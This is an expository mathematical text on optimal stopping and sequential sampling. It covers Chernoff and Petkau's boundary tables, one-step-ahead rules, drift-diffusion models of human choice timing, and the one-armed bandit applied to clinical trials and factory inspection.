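The method is inefficient for computing many correct digits, since halving the grid step in w takes eight times the work. A fixed grid would also be impractical for the range Chernoff and Petkau wanted, from s near 0 to s of one million, so they worked in overlapping phases, each with steps in s four times as long as in the one before. On a test problem with a known solution, the computed boundary was within 0.4% of the true one and the expected cost within about 0.03%. For a related problem from clinical trials, a full run took about half a minute of computer time and cost around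 two dollars.

The method replaces single observations with a continuous path, then divides that path into discrete steps. Chernoff and Petkau explain that the new steps can be as fine or as coarse as is convenient, and that one calculation serves every price, noise level, standard and prior.

Their table of the boundary is the easiest approximation to use. The buyer computes t(c/σ)^(2/3), which is 1/s, and looks up how many posterior standard deviations, each σ/√t, the estimate must be from the standard before stopping.

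| t(c/σ)^(2/3) | Standard deviations needed to stop | Chance that the choice is wrong | t in the example with L = 2,154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3.66 | 0.01% | 6 |
| 0.01 | 3.07 | 0.1% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 2.11 | 1.8% | 108 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 5.2% | 215 |
| 0.2 | 1.13 | 13% | 431 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 30% | 1,077 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 41% | 2,154 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 49% | 10,772 |

For s between 3 and 40, the second column is within about 2% of 0.705 ln s. The limit for small s works well for s ≤ 1. At s = 1, s²/4 is 0.25 and the true value is 0.234. The limit for large s becomes accurate much more slowly. At s = 100, the formula √(3 ln s) gives 3.72 standard deviations, but the true value is 3.07, and at s = 1,000,000 the formula is still 5% too high. Chick and Frazier (2009) mention a quick approximation that covers s up to 6,300, so users need not solve the equation.

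The older sequential likelihood ratio test, in its usual form, stops when the running total of the observations reaches a fixed level. Chernoff and Petkau also list the optimal boundary for this total, which in scaled units stays between 0.44 and 0.52 as t(c/σ)^(2/3) goes from 0.04 to 0.34. In this range, which is about 90 to 730 observations in the example, a fixed level is close to the best rule. Outside it, the fixed level is too high, and the buyer keeps sampling for too long.

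### What the freedom to stop is worth

In the example, Chick and colleagues solve the equation numerically and find an expected sample of 119.0 observations and an expected total cost of 194.7. The best single batch needed 207 observations and had an expected total cost of 418.6. The expected sampling cost falls from 207 to 119 and the expected opportunity cost from 212 to 76, so the buyer makes better decisions with less data.

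A simulation with 10,000 runs gave an average of 119.3 observations and an average cost of 189.0. The difference between 189.0 and 194.7 is probably due to chance. Most runs end with the right choice and no loss, but a few end with a loss of thousands, so the average still varies noticeably from one set of 10,000 runs to another. Judging by the errors Chick and Frazier report for similar simulations, the standard error here should be between 4 and 10.

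The advantage grows as observations become cheaper. At a price of 1/8, the tables of Chernoff and Petkau imply an expected cost of about 53, with about 270 observations. The best batch has 594 observations and an expected cost of 148.9. The cost of the best batch falls in proportion to the square root of c, while the cost of stopping at any moment falls in proportion to c^(2/3) when the price is small. Only gaps of about L or less between θ and the standard add much to the expected cost. Each such gap costs something of the order of L, and the prior probability of one is also proportional to L, so the expected cost is proportional to L², and therefore to c^(2/3).

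The sample size is hard to predict, however, with a mean of 119 and a standard deviation of 164. If θ is 44,700 above the standard, which is one prior standard deviation, an estimate unaffected by noise would leave the band after about 40 observations. This would take about 240 observations if θ is 10,000 above, and about 940 if it is 2,000 above. Noise changes these numbers, and for small gaps it usually makes sampling end sooner, sometimes with the estimate on the wrong side of the standard. An organisation that has to reserve laboratory time or hire interviewers in advance may prefer the predictable batch of 207, though the model includes no cost for an uncertain sample size.

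Free stopping also helps with some projects that are barely profitable with a fixed batch. For the option with a prior mean of −1 and readings at 0.0001 each, the best batch of 242 readings had an expected profit of 0.024. With free stopping, the tables imply an expected profit of about 0.047 from about 180 readings on average. Sampling often ends early because the option soon looks even worse than expected.

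Being able to stop at any moment also reduces the harm from a prior that is too wide. For such a prior, the square-root rule recommended a batch of only about 21 observations. If θ is near zero, a buyer who can check the estimate along the way would find it well inside a band of about ±67,000 at that point and would keep observing. This does not help an overconfident buyer, who makes no observations at all if the prior mean already lies outside the band.

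### Accepting more doubt as the sample grows

The third column of the table gives the posterior probability, at the moment of stopping, that the chosen option is the worse one. This probability rises steadily with the sample size. In the example, a buyer who stops at t = 22 is 99.9% sure of having chosen the better option, while one who stops at t = 1,077 is only 70% sure. Chernoff and Petkau describe the optimal rule as a series of significance tests whose level changes as information accumulates. The conventional 5% level would be right only at about t = 210 in this example.

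Chick and colleagues explain the pattern by the size of the possible losses. After few observations, θ may still be far on the wrong side of the standard, so a mistake could be very expensive and the buyer demands strong evidence. After many observations, an estimate near the standard means that θ is near it too, so a mistake costs little.

This is only part of the reason. It would be the whole reason if the buyer always stopped at the same expected opportunity cost, but the opportunity cost accepted at the boundary also rises, from about 2 when t is 10 to 56 when t is 100 and 550 when t is 1,000. The other part of the reason is that each observation moves the estimate less as t grows. At t = 10, one observation typically moves it by 9,500, so a few more can remove most of the remaining risk. At t = 1,000, one observation moves it by 100, and the buyer would have to pay for hundreds to make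 a real difference.

If θ instead has only two possible values, the loss from a mistake does not shrink as the data come in, and how much the buyer learns from another observation depends only on the current probabilities. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* notes that this version does not change with time once it is written in terms of the probability of one of the two values instead of the running total. The stopping boundary is then a fixed probability. A stopping rule with constant error therefore suits a buyer who knows the size of the gap but not its sign, rather than one who has a normal belief about the gap.

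Like the best single batch, the rule gives no guarantee for any particular θ, so a regulator who wants to limit false approvals for every possible θ cannot rely on it.

### Looking only one observation ahead

The equation for V is awkward because it depends on every later decision. A simpler rule is to continue while the next observation alone is worth more than it costs, σ̃Ψ(|μ − m|/σ̃) > c, and otherwise stop. This one-step rule needs no tables. It also never continues when stopping would be better, because whenever it continues, buying one observation and then stopping is already better than stopping now.

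The one-step rule can stop too early. Suppose the workshop pays 20 dollars a run and the first run gives 1.6, which moves the estimate from 1 to 1.3. A second run alone is worth 19.3 dollars, so the one-step rule ends the trial. But two more runs together are worth 45.5 dollars and cost 40. A better plan is to make one more run, then another only if the estimate lands within 0.82 of zero, which has a probability of 27%. This plan is worth about 43.5 dollars and costs 25.5 on average, for a net gain of 18. The option of a fourth and fifth run could only add to that gain.

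Chick and Frazier measured the loss in one million simulated problems for each of two priors, with σ = 100,000, c = 1, and both the prior mean and the standard at 0. The table shows the sum of the average sampling cost and the average opportunity cost. Its last row, for the best single batch, comes from the batch formula.

| Rule | Observations, n0 = 1 | Total cost, n0 = 1 | Observations, n0 = 100 | Total cost, n0 = 100 |
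|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal boundary | 64 | 97 | 322 | 585 |
| Continue while some batch is worth its price | 29 | 158 | 137 | 770 |
| One-step rule | 7 | 1,110 | 11 | 2,515 |
| Best single batch | 140 | 281 | 374 | 819 |

The one-step rule does worse than a single batch of the right size, even though it lets the buyer check the results after every observation. Its shortfall is 2.5% of the expected reward when n0 is 1 and 57% when n0 is 100 (Chick and Frazier). The first figure is small only because the reward is about 39,800, most of which the buyer would collect after a handful of observations. Counting only the costs the buyer can influence, the one-step rule is eleven times as expensive as the optimum.

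The stopping boundaries show why. At t = 10, the optimal buyer stops when the estimate is 109,000 from the standard, and the one-step buyer stops at 32,000. At t = 500 the distances are 4,570 and 440, a factor of ten. By t = 5,000 they are 99 and 25, and both shrink to zero near the upper limit on the sample. Chick and Frazier locate the worst range at roughly 80 to 3,000 effective observations. A buyer whose prior is worth 100 observations starts inside that range, and the estimate needs only a few readings to leave the one-step buyer's narrower band.

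So the one-step rule fails when each observation is weak compared with the belief it has to change. The cause is the S-shaped value of a batch, which also applies partway through sampling. The rule does less harm when a single observation carries a lot of information.

A simple fix is to continue whenever some batch of further observations would be worth its price. The buyer still takes one observation at a time and checks again after each. The second row of the table shows that this recovers most of the loss, and it remains practical with several unknown options, when solving the full equation is unwieldy. The rule still stops too early because it values a batch as if the buyer had to complete it. When n0 is 100, it takes 137 observations, compared with 322 for the best rule, and its net reward is 5.5% lower.

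## People choosing between two items: speed and accuracy

A hungry person choosing between two snacks has much the same problem as Chernoff's buyer. They do not know exactly how much they would enjoy either snack, and thinking for longer gives a clearer idea but takes time. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) works out when to stop thinking and choose. In its model, each second of thought lowers the person's payoff by c and brings noisy evidence about the value of each item. Only the difference in value matters, so let θ be the left item's value minus the right item's, and let Z be the running total of the differences in evidence. After n seconds, Z is normal with mean θn and variance σ²n. When the person stops, they take the left item if they expect θ to be positive. This is the problem of the previous section with a standard of m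 = 0.

Psychologists have used running totals of this kind since the 1960s to explain which option people choose and how long they take. In their drift-diffusion model, Z drifts at an average rate of θ, and the person responds when Z reaches a boundary at b or −b. The oldest version keeps b constant. Fudenberg and colleagues show that whether this is optimal depends on what the person believes about θ beforehand.

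### A gap of known size

Suppose the person is certain that one item is better by exactly g, but has no idea which. Then θ is either g or −g. Bayes' rule compares how likely the total Z would be in the two cases, and the ratio of the two normal densities is

exp{[(Z + gn)² − (Z − gn)²] / (2σ²n)} = exp(2gZ/σ²)

The time n cancels, so a total of 3 leads to the same belief after two seconds as after twenty. The penalty for waiting another second and the information expected from it are also the same in both cases, so the best decision is the same and the optimal boundary is constant. If Z is at zero after a minute, the person has learned nothing, because they are still sure that the items differ by g.

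The chance of a correct choice is also constant. Whenever the person stops, the odds that they are right are exp(2gb/σ²) to 1.

### A gap of unknown size

Now suppose that the person's beliefs about the two values are independent normal distributions with the same mean and variance. Their belief about the gap is then normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/n0, where n0 is now the number of seconds of thought that the prior is worth. With t = n0 + n, the estimated gap is Z/t and the variance of the belief is σ²/t.

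A total near zero after a long time now means that the items are probably almost equally good. The boundary on the estimate therefore narrows to zero, as derived in the previous section, and is about σ²/(4ct²) when t is large. Since the evidence Z is t times the estimate, its boundary is then about σ²/(4ct).

As with Chernoff's buyer, new evidence moves the estimate less and less, and the expected loss from a mistake shrinks. Fudenberg and colleagues compare this with a problem that Bather solved in 1962, in which the person knows what a correct answer is worth but not how clear the evidence will be. There, new evidence still moves the estimate less and less, but the loss from a mistake stays the same, and the boundary falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t.

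The boundary on the evidence can rise before it falls. In Chernoff and Petkau's table, it rises until t(c/σ)^(2/3) is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. A person who starts with a very wide prior takes the first evidence almost at face value, so a small total is enough to make them stop early. By contrast, someone who values their time highly chooses while n is still small compared with n0, and the boundary hardly moves in that time. A constant boundary could therefore describe quick choices well even if the person is behaving optimally.

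Fudenberg and colleagues also let the person divide their attention between the items. If the two priors are equally wide, the best policy is to attend equally to both throughout, because the variance of the gap is the sum of the two items' variances and attention to either item has diminishing returns.

### Why slower choices are less accurate

If an experimenter interrupts people at random moments, those given more time have more evidence and choose better. When people decide for themselves when to stop, two effects tend to make slower choices less accurate.

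For a single pair of items, every path of evidence that ends at the upper boundary has a mirror image that ends at the lower one. If the true gap between the items is θ, the same algebra as before gives odds of exp(2|θ|b(n)/σ²) to 1 that a choice made at time n is correct. Later choices on that pair are therefore less accurate if the boundary falls over time, and equally accurate if it stays constant.

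The other effect appears when someone makes many choices with different gaps. Quick choices are mostly easy ones with large gaps, and the slow choices that remain are mostly hard. When the person stops at time t, the estimated gap is b/t and its standard deviation is σ/√t, so the average chance of being right is Φ(b/(σ√t)). That chance falls with t unless the boundary b rises at least as fast as √t.

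The table compares the optimal boundary, calculated from Chernoff and Petkau's figures, with a constant boundary of 1.60. Both are for a person whose initial belief about the gap has a standard deviation of one dollar and carries as much information as one second of thought. Each second of thought costs the person 3.2 cents.

| Seconds before choosing | Optimal boundary | Correct, all pairs | Correct, pairs 50 cents apart | Constant boundary: correct, all pairs | Constant boundary: correct, pairs 50 cents apart |
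|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 87% | 83% | 87% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.19 | 70% | 77% | 76% | 83% |
| 9 | 0.73 | 59% | 67% | 69% | 83% |

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that under the optimal boundary, average accuracy never rises with decision time, even while the boundary is rising. They assume that the person's prior matches the pairs of items they actually face. The result applies to a single person's choices, but across people slower choices can be more accurate, because someone in less of a hurry thinks longer and chooses better.

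The last two columns matter for the experiments because a constant boundary also makes slow choices less accurate on average when the gaps vary. Slow errors alone therefore cannot show that people lower their boundaries, so researchers have to examine accuracy and timing for gaps of a given size.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that practically any boundary is optimal for some way the cost of time could vary, which also makes it hard to infer optimality from behaviour. A falling boundary supports their theory only if the cost per second is roughly constant.

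### Do people's boundaries fall?

Fudenberg and colleagues tested the model on choices between snacks that Krajbich, Armel and Rangel had collected for a 2010 paper. The 39 participants had not eaten for three hours. They rated 70 foods from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices between pairs, knowing that they would have to stay for half an hour and eat the food they had chosen in one of the pairs. Fudenberg and colleagues treated the difference in ratings as the true gap and fitted a boundary of the form 1/(g + hn), with constants g and h, where h = 0 means the boundary doesn't fall. They rejected h = 0 for 36 of the 39 participants, and this form fitted better than an exponentially falling boundary for 30 of the 39.

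The raw times give weaker support. Only 12 people were significantly faster when they chose the higher-rated food than when they did not, and seven were slower, though not significantly. People made few wrong choices, so a difference is hard to detect. The ratings also only approximate what people want, and if they are noisy, some choices counted as errors were for the food the person preferred.

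In *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, Bhui (2019) avoided the problem of ratings by setting the values himself. He showed 23 students at Caltech a cloud of 100 dots, some moving left, some right and the rest at random. He drew the numbers moving left and right from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 7, and told the students the distribution. They earned money in proportion to the number of dots moving in the direction they chose, so a larger gap between the two numbers was easier to see and worth more, as the theory requires. Each student made 200 choices, took about four seconds over each and chose correctly about two thirds of the time.

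A falling boundary fitted best for 21 of the 23 students. For 16 of them, the best fit was the approximation σ²/(4ct), which has no more free parameters than a constant boundary. After allowing for the size of the gap, accuracy fell by about one percentage point with each extra second. The constant boundary explained average times and accuracy equally well but predicted more very long deliberations than the students made. These results are the best evidence that people behave as if they had a normal belief about the gap, though they come from 23 students with strong quantitative training.

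Bhui cites contrary evidence from a 2015 reanalysis by Hawkins and colleagues, the most comprehensive at the time. It mostly favoured constant boundaries in perceptual tasks, although the best model varied a good deal between studies. Bhui's explanation is that most such tasks give the same reward for every correct answer, however hard the question. This removes one of the two reasons for the boundary to fall, so any fall should be smaller and harder to detect. Nobody has yet measured how much of the disagreement this explains.

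A second dispute is about which constant-boundary model to compare with a falling boundary. Psychologists often let the drift and the starting point of the evidence vary randomly from one trial to the next, which produces slow errors even when the boundary is constant. Bhui left this variation out because, with so many free parameters, the data cannot pin down a falling boundary. In *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics under conflict* (2025), the best model had falling boundaries and fit the longest response times better than a constant boundary with random variation.

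Boundaries can also fall for reasons unrelated to the gap. According to *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, people answer with less confidence as a deadline approaches, so a time limit in an experiment can produce a falling boundary by itself. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews models of traffic decisions, such as whether to cross a road. It counts 17 cases with a constant boundary and 10 in which at least one model had a falling one, though in two of those 10 the researchers ultimately preferred the constant boundary. When the boundary falls in these models, it usually depends on the distance, speed or arrival time of the traffic, not on how long the person has been thinking. Two studies found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate arrival times, which a steadily falling boundary cannot reproduce.

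In *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (Khodadadi and colleagues, 2017), participants had a limited total time for a series of easy and hard decisions. When no cue showed which kind was coming, the best strategy was to use a single falling boundary for every decision. Participants instead tried to judge the difficulty first and then set their boundary to suit it, which is sensible but not optimal.

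The theory also implies that choice time depends on the gap in value between the items, not on how good they are overall, so choosing between two excellent snacks should take as long as choosing between two mediocre ones with the same gap. Bhui's students behaved this way. He notes that Pirrone and colleagues, among others, have found that both people and monkeys choose faster when both options are good. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that discounting would have this effect, because delay loses more value when the expected reward is higher. They consider it a poor explanation for laboratory choices, which take seconds and are rewarded only at the end of the session.

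### Too many observations or too few?

The fits to snack choices and moving dots can't show whether people think for the right length of time, because the participants weren't charged for time and the researchers inferred its cost, c, from their behaviour. A student who dawdles therefore appears to have a low c. In Bhui's experiment the average gap was about eight dots, so a wrong choice cost about 1.6 cents in the first half and 3.2 cents in the second. Whether four seconds is too long to spend on that choice depends on what else the student could do with the time.

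Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021), in *Learning to hesitate*, had people choose between two options of uncertain value and let them pay for more information first. Because the information had an explicit price, the researchers could calculate the optimal number of purchases. People bought too much information when they should have bought little, and too little when they should have bought a lot.

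Descamps and colleagues show that random errors in comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing can lead people to buy too much information when they should buy little, and too little when they should buy a lot, even if they have no bias for or against information. Someone who should stop at once can only err by continuing, while someone who should buy ten observations has ten chances to stop too early. With practice, participants came closer to the optimum when information was relatively expensive.

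When observations use up time, the usual criticism is that people decide too slowly. Olschewski, Mullett and Stewart, in *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs*, varied both the cost of time and whether people knew the size of the gap between two lotteries in advance, so the experiments test the two priors directly. Participants responded to the cost of time, but stopped too late when they did not know the gap, as one would expect if their boundaries fell too slowly.

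Oud and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016 with an experiment in which participants had to pick the larger of two sets of twinkling dots. Giving each person a deadline based on their own earlier behaviour raised their earnings, although the deadline gave them no new information about the dots. Bhui replied that the gain was only about 15 cents on average pay of $18.29, or less than 1%. That is a fair measure of what the deadlines achieved, but the full loss from stopping at the wrong moments may be larger, because a crude time limit recovers only part of it.

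Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) varied the cost of time in a laboratory experiment and argue that both slow small-stakes decisions and slow errors are compatible with rational behaviour. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, people discover that the stakes are small only by thinking about the items. If two snacks are almost equally good, the evidence stays near zero, and the person stops only when the falling boundary reaches it. The time will seem wasted to an observer who already knows that the snacks are nearly equal.

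## The one-armed bandit: a new drug, a standard drug and a fixed number of patients

In the problems so far, the observations came first and the payoff came at the end. A doctor who tries out a new drug is also treating patients, so each observation is a payoff. There is no fee for an observation, but the patient gives up the benefit they might have had from the standard drug. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, and Chernoff (1967), in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, worked out how long the doctor should keep trying the new drug.

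Suppose that N patients will need treatment, one after another, and that the doctor sees each result before treating the next patient. The standard drug has a known average result m. The new drug has an unknown average result θ, about which the doctor has a normal belief. If n patients receive the new drug, the expected total is

Nm + n(θ − m)

Only the second term depends on the doctor's choices. A doctor who knew θ would give the new drug to everyone or to no one. Without knowing θ, the doctor chooses n as the results come in, to maximize the expected value of n(θ − m).

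The problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler who does not know a machine's average payout may play it up to N times and can walk away at any point. Walking away corresponds to using the standard drug and has a payoff of zero.

### Why the switch is final

The doctor learns nothing from giving the standard drug, because its average result is already known. Suppose a plan gives the standard drug to patient 10 and the new drug to patient 11. Swapping the two treatments leaves the expected total unchanged, and after patient 11 the doctor knows just as much as under the original plan. The swap also makes the new drug's result available one patient earlier, which can only help. By repeating such swaps, the doctor can move every use of the new drug ahead of every use of the standard drug without lowering the expected total. The doctor therefore needs to decide only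 when to stop using the new drug, and never has a reason to go back to it.

There is also no upper boundary, only a lower one. Chernoff's buyer needed an upper boundary because every observation cost money. Here, when the new drug looks better, the doctor would use it anyway, so they give up nothing by learning more about it.

Clayton and Berry, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Bandits*, describe the rule through a break-even value, which is how effective the standard drug must be for both drugs to be equally good choices for the next patient. For a given belief about the new drug, this value never falls as the number of remaining patients rises. A doctor who has rightly switched to the standard drug therefore has no reason to switch back as fewer patients remain. If the number of remaining patients unexpectedly grows, returning to the new drug may be right.

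The result can also fail when patients differ. In *One-armed bandit process with a covariate*, Liang, Wang and Yi (2013) let the new drug's benefit depend on something the doctor can measure, such as age. A break-even value still determines the choice for each patient, but the doctor may give one patient the standard drug and the next the new one.

### Trying a drug that looks worse

Let t again stand for n0 + n, and let V(μ, n) be the best expected gain over the standard from the patients still to come, when the estimate is μ and n patients have had the new drug. Then

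V(μ, n) = the larger of 0 and μ − m + E[V(μ + σ̃Z, n + 1)], with σ̃ = σ/√(t(t + 1))

and V is zero once all N patients have had treatment.

The last patient should get whichever drug has the higher estimate, because nobody is left to benefit from the result. With two patients left, the new drug can be worth trying even if its estimate is below the standard by some amount d. The first patient then loses d on average, but the result may lift the estimate above the standard, which gives the second patient an expected gain of σ̃Ψ(d/σ̃). The loss and the gain are equal when d is 0.28σ̃, so the doctor should try the new drug if d is less than that.

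More patients justify a larger sacrifice. Clayton and Berry examine the extreme case in which a single result reveals everything about the new drug. For a normal belief, trying it on the first patient is then worthwhile if

d < (N − 1)σ0Ψ(d/σ0)

With 100 patients, the doctor should try the new drug even if its prior mean is 1.7 prior standard deviations below the standard drug's mean, which gives it only a 4% chance of being better. Trying it risks a worse treatment for one patient but could lead to a better one for the other 99.

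Real results are much noisier, which makes it a mistake to look only one patient ahead. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have had the new drug, that the standard drug cures 50%, and that the doctor had almost no prior information. A doctor who asks only whether one more result would justify the expected loss in cures will abandon the new drug if it has cured fewer than 48.5%. The best rule keeps using the new drug unless its cure rate is below about 40%, again because the value of a batch of results is S-shaped in the size of the batch.

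Clayton and Berry also prove a "stay-with-a-winner" rule, which Bradt, Johnson and Karlin had shown in 1956 for drugs that either succeed or fail. If the new drug is the right choice for this patient and it succeeds, it is the right choice for the next one too. When results can take many values, the result has to exceed a threshold for the new drug to remain the right choice. Clayton and Berry's proof does not require normally distributed results.

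### Chernoff's boundary

As in the problem of the unknown sign, Chernoff replaced the patients with a continuous path, so one calculation works for every noise level and every N. He started with a doctor who has no prior information, so t is the number of patients who have had the new drug. He combined formulas for the two ends of the boundary with backward induction and some freehand interpolation between them.

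The boundary is the number of standard deviations, each σ/√t, by which the estimate must be below the standard before the doctor switches. It depends only on t/N, the share of the horizon that the doctor has used. The right-hand columns apply it to 10,000 patients and a standard drug that cures 50%, for which σ is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

| Share of horizon used | Standard deviations below the standard | Nominal significance level | Patients treated, if N = 10,000 | Switch if the cure rate is below | Shortfall in cures |
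|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.05 | 2% | 100 | 0.398 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 14% | 1,000 | 0.483 | 17 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 22% | 2,500 | 0.492 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 29% | 5,000 | 0.496 | 20 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 36% | 7,500 | 0.498 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 42% | 9,000 | 0.499 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 50% | 10,000 | 0.500 | 0 |

The cure rate in the fifth column is p0 − α√(p0(1 − p0)/n), where p0 is the standard's cure rate and α is the number in the second column. (Chernoff prints a second table with these distances already divided by √n, but its label contains a stray factor of 2. Taken literally, it would set the limit after 100 patients at about 0.29.)

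After 100 patients, the doctor drops the new drug only if it has cured 39 or fewer. After 5,000 patients, 2,480 cures are too few, although that is less than half a percentage point below the standard drug's cure rate. The last column compares the new drug's cures with the number expected from the standard drug in the same patients. The permitted shortfall peaks at about 20 cures, or roughly 0.4σ√N, so a doctor who follows the rule never ends up much more than 20 cures behind the 5,000 expected from the standard drug.

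The third column is the significance level at which a statistician would reject the hypothesis that the two drugs are equally good, if this were the only look at the data. Chernoff uses it to describe the rule and warns against treating it as an ordinary error rate, since the doctor checks the data after every patient. A conventional drug trial requires evidence that the new drug is better, whereas here the doctor keeps using it until the evidence shows that it is worse. Continuing with the new drug may help thousands of later patients, while using the standard drug provides no new information.

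For the early stages, Chernoff gives a simple approximation: the nominal significance level is about 2t/N. A short calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose that the estimate is z standard deviations below the standard. Giving the next patient the new drug then loses zσ/√t on average. In return, the result moves the estimate at random, with variance σ²/t². At the boundary, the value of continuing and its slope are both zero, so the move is worth half its variance times the curvature of the value. When N is large, the part of the value that curves strongly is N(σ/√t)Ψ(z), the gain that the whole horizon would bring if θ were known. The second derivative of Ψ is φ, so the move is worth Nσφ(z)/(2t√t). Setting this equal to the expected loss gives

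φ(z)/z = 2t/N

and for large z the left-hand side is nearly Φ(−z), the significance level.

The approximation gives the correct 2% when the doctor has used 1% of the horizon. At 10% it gives 20% instead of 14%. Solving it for z gives Chernoff's other form,

z ≈ √(2 ln(N/t) − ln(16π ln(N/t)))

which yields 3.50 when t/N is one in 10,000, against 3.55 in his table. It fails at 10%, where the quantity under the root is negative.

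Near the end of the horizon, Chernoff's formula is z ≈ 0.639√(1 − t/N). Multiplying by σ/√t gives a distance of 0.639σ̃, where σ̃ is now the predictive standard deviation for all the remaining patients together. So the doctor should continue while the shortfall is less than about two thirds of the distance the estimate could typically still move.

The normal approximation is poor for the first few patients. Chernoff shows that if the drug never works, the number of failures in a row that should end the trial grows in proportion to log N. With a standard cure rate of 50%, the boundary gives about nine failures for 10,000 patients and 16 for a million. Chernoff's simpler formulas give 13 to 18 for 10,000 patients because they keep only the leading term.

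### Prior knowledge as a head start

A doctor with a prior uses the same table. The prior's n0 observations count as patients already treated, so the path starts at t = n0 instead of zero and the horizon becomes N + n0. For cure rates, Chernoff represents the prior as a number of fictitious patients, some of them cured.

Suppose an earlier study has convinced the doctor that the new drug cures about 60% of patients, and this belief counts as much as 25 observed patients. After the doctor has treated 100 patients, t is 125 and the horizon is 10,025. The doctor then switches to the standard drug only if the posterior mean is below about 0.412, which means 36 or fewer cures among the 100. If the prior had the same weight but were centred on 40%, the limit would be 41 cures, compared with 39 without a prior.

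If the starting point is already below the boundary, every patient should get the standard drug. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's clinic, with its prior of 45% worth 51 patients, a fixed trial of 50 was worthwhile only if about 600 others would follow. That prior estimate is 0.71 standard deviations below the standard drug's 50%. According to the table, the new drug is still worth trying at that distance if the prior's 51 patients are no more than about 30% of the extended horizon. After allowing for patients who arrive one at a time, this means the clinic must expect somewhere between 100 and 200 patients in all. The expected gain is tiny at that point because the doctor will probably give up after a few failures, but the likely loss is equally small.

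### The same problem on a factory floor

Chernoff and Ray originally solved the problem for a factory. It has made N items, of which an unknown fraction θ are defective. Checking an item costs c, and a worker replaces any defective item that a check reveals. Each defective item that reaches a customer costs the factory k more than a replacement would have done. If the factory checks n items and ships the rest, its expected cost is

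nc + (N − n)kθ = Nkθ − kn(θ − c/k)

The first term on the right does not depend on n, so the factory should maximize the expected value of n(θ − c/k). This is the doctor's problem with c/k in place of the standard drug's cure rate. Checking an item corresponds to giving a patient the new drug, and a high defect rate corresponds to a high cure rate because it makes checking worthwhile. Shipping the remaining items unchecked corresponds to the final switch. The workshop's trial runs produced only information, but a check also removes any defect it finds, so its effective price is c minus the expected saving.

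Suppose that the factory has 10,000 items, a check costs $1 and a defective item that reaches a customer costs $50. Checking breaks even at a defect rate of 2%. According to the table, after 1,000 checks the factory should ship the rest if it has found 15 defective items or fewer, although the break-even number is 20. After 5,000 checks the limit is 94, and the break-even number is 100.

Chernoff and Ray compare the best rule with a simpler plan by Anscombe, in which the factory checks a fixed number of items, plus another fixed number for each defective item it finds. In the example, 250 checks plus 50 for each defective item would be a reasonable choice. This plan lets the number of defective items fall five short of the break-even number at any stage. The table's limit is between about four and six from 10% to 75% of the horizon, so the simple plan stays close to it there, but near the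 end it checks too many items.

### What ignorance costs

If the doctor could learn θ before treating anyone, the expected gain over using only the standard drug would be

Nσ0Ψ((m − μ0)/σ0)

when the prior mean is below the standard. This grows in proportion to N. Chernoff reports that the best rule falls short of the gain with known θ by an amount that grows only as (log N)².

One logarithm comes from the boundary and the other from the prior. Suppose that the new drug is worse than the standard by g. Early on, the doctor switches when the estimate is roughly √(2 ln(N/t)) standard deviations below the standard. Without noise, the estimate would reach that point after about 2σ² ln(Ng²/σ²)/g² patients. Each of them loses g, so the total loss is about

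2σ² ln(Ng²/σ²)/g

The loss therefore grows as the gap shrinks, until the gap reaches about σ/√N, which is too small to matter much even over the whole horizon. But smaller gaps are also less probable: the prior probability that the gap lies between g and 2g is roughly proportional to g, which cancels the g in the denominator. So each doubling of the gap, from σ/√N up to the width of the prior, contributes a similar amount, apart from the logarithm already in the formula. The number of doublings is proportional to log N, which gives the second logarithm. The loss from wrongly abandoning a better drug is comparatively small when N is large. The total has a leading term of ½σ²(log N)² times the prior density at the standard.

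When N rises from 10,000 to a million, (log N)² rises by a factor of 2.25, so the loss per patient falls by a factor of more than 40. The leading term is too crude to predict the loss for 10,000 patients, because slower-growing terms still matter at that size.

The logarithm also makes it less important to know N. No doctor can say how many patients will need treatment before a better drug replaces both. Chernoff considers this a serious difficulty, but finds the effect of raising N from a million to ten billion remarkably small. After 100 patients, that change lowers the observed cure rate below which the doctor abandons the new drug from 32% to 23%. Even so, a wrong N loses few cures. Suppose that the true N is 10,000, the doctor believes it is 100,000, and the new drug cures 45% of patients when the standard cures 50%. Ignoring noise, the doctor will give the new drug to about 530 patients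 instead of 260, which loses about 13 cures. A doctor who sets N too low is more likely to abandon a good drug after early bad luck.

Chernoff mentions discounting as another way to avoid choosing N. Each patient counts for slightly less than the one before, and the sequence of patients never ends.

### Other kinds of results, and no prior

Cures, defects and survival times are not normally distributed. In *Asymptotic Bayes Analysis for the Finite-Horizon One-Armed-Bandit Problem*, Burnetas and Katehakis (2003) study results from a one-parameter exponential family, a class that includes success rates, counts, waiting times and normal results with known variance. They prove that the best rule approaches a simple limit as the horizon grows.

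Adusumilli (2021), in *Risk and Optimal Policies in Bandit Experiments*, considers gaps of the order of σ/√N, which are hard to detect quickly but still matter. For such gaps and a large N, the doctor loses nothing by treating the results as normal, whatever their actual distribution, under mild conditions. The doctor needs to know only how many patients have had the new drug and the sum of their results. The doctor also loses little by reviewing the results only at intervals, if the intervals are a small part of the horizon. The same mathematics lets the doctor replace an unknown variance with an estimate from the data, although Adusumilli notes that it does not determine how many patients to use for that estimate.

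Adusumilli also drops the prior and looks for the rule whose worst case is best. The measure has to be the loss compared with the better drug. If the doctor looked only at the worst possible total, the answer would be never to try anything new. For large N, every rule has an expected loss of at least

0.373σ√N

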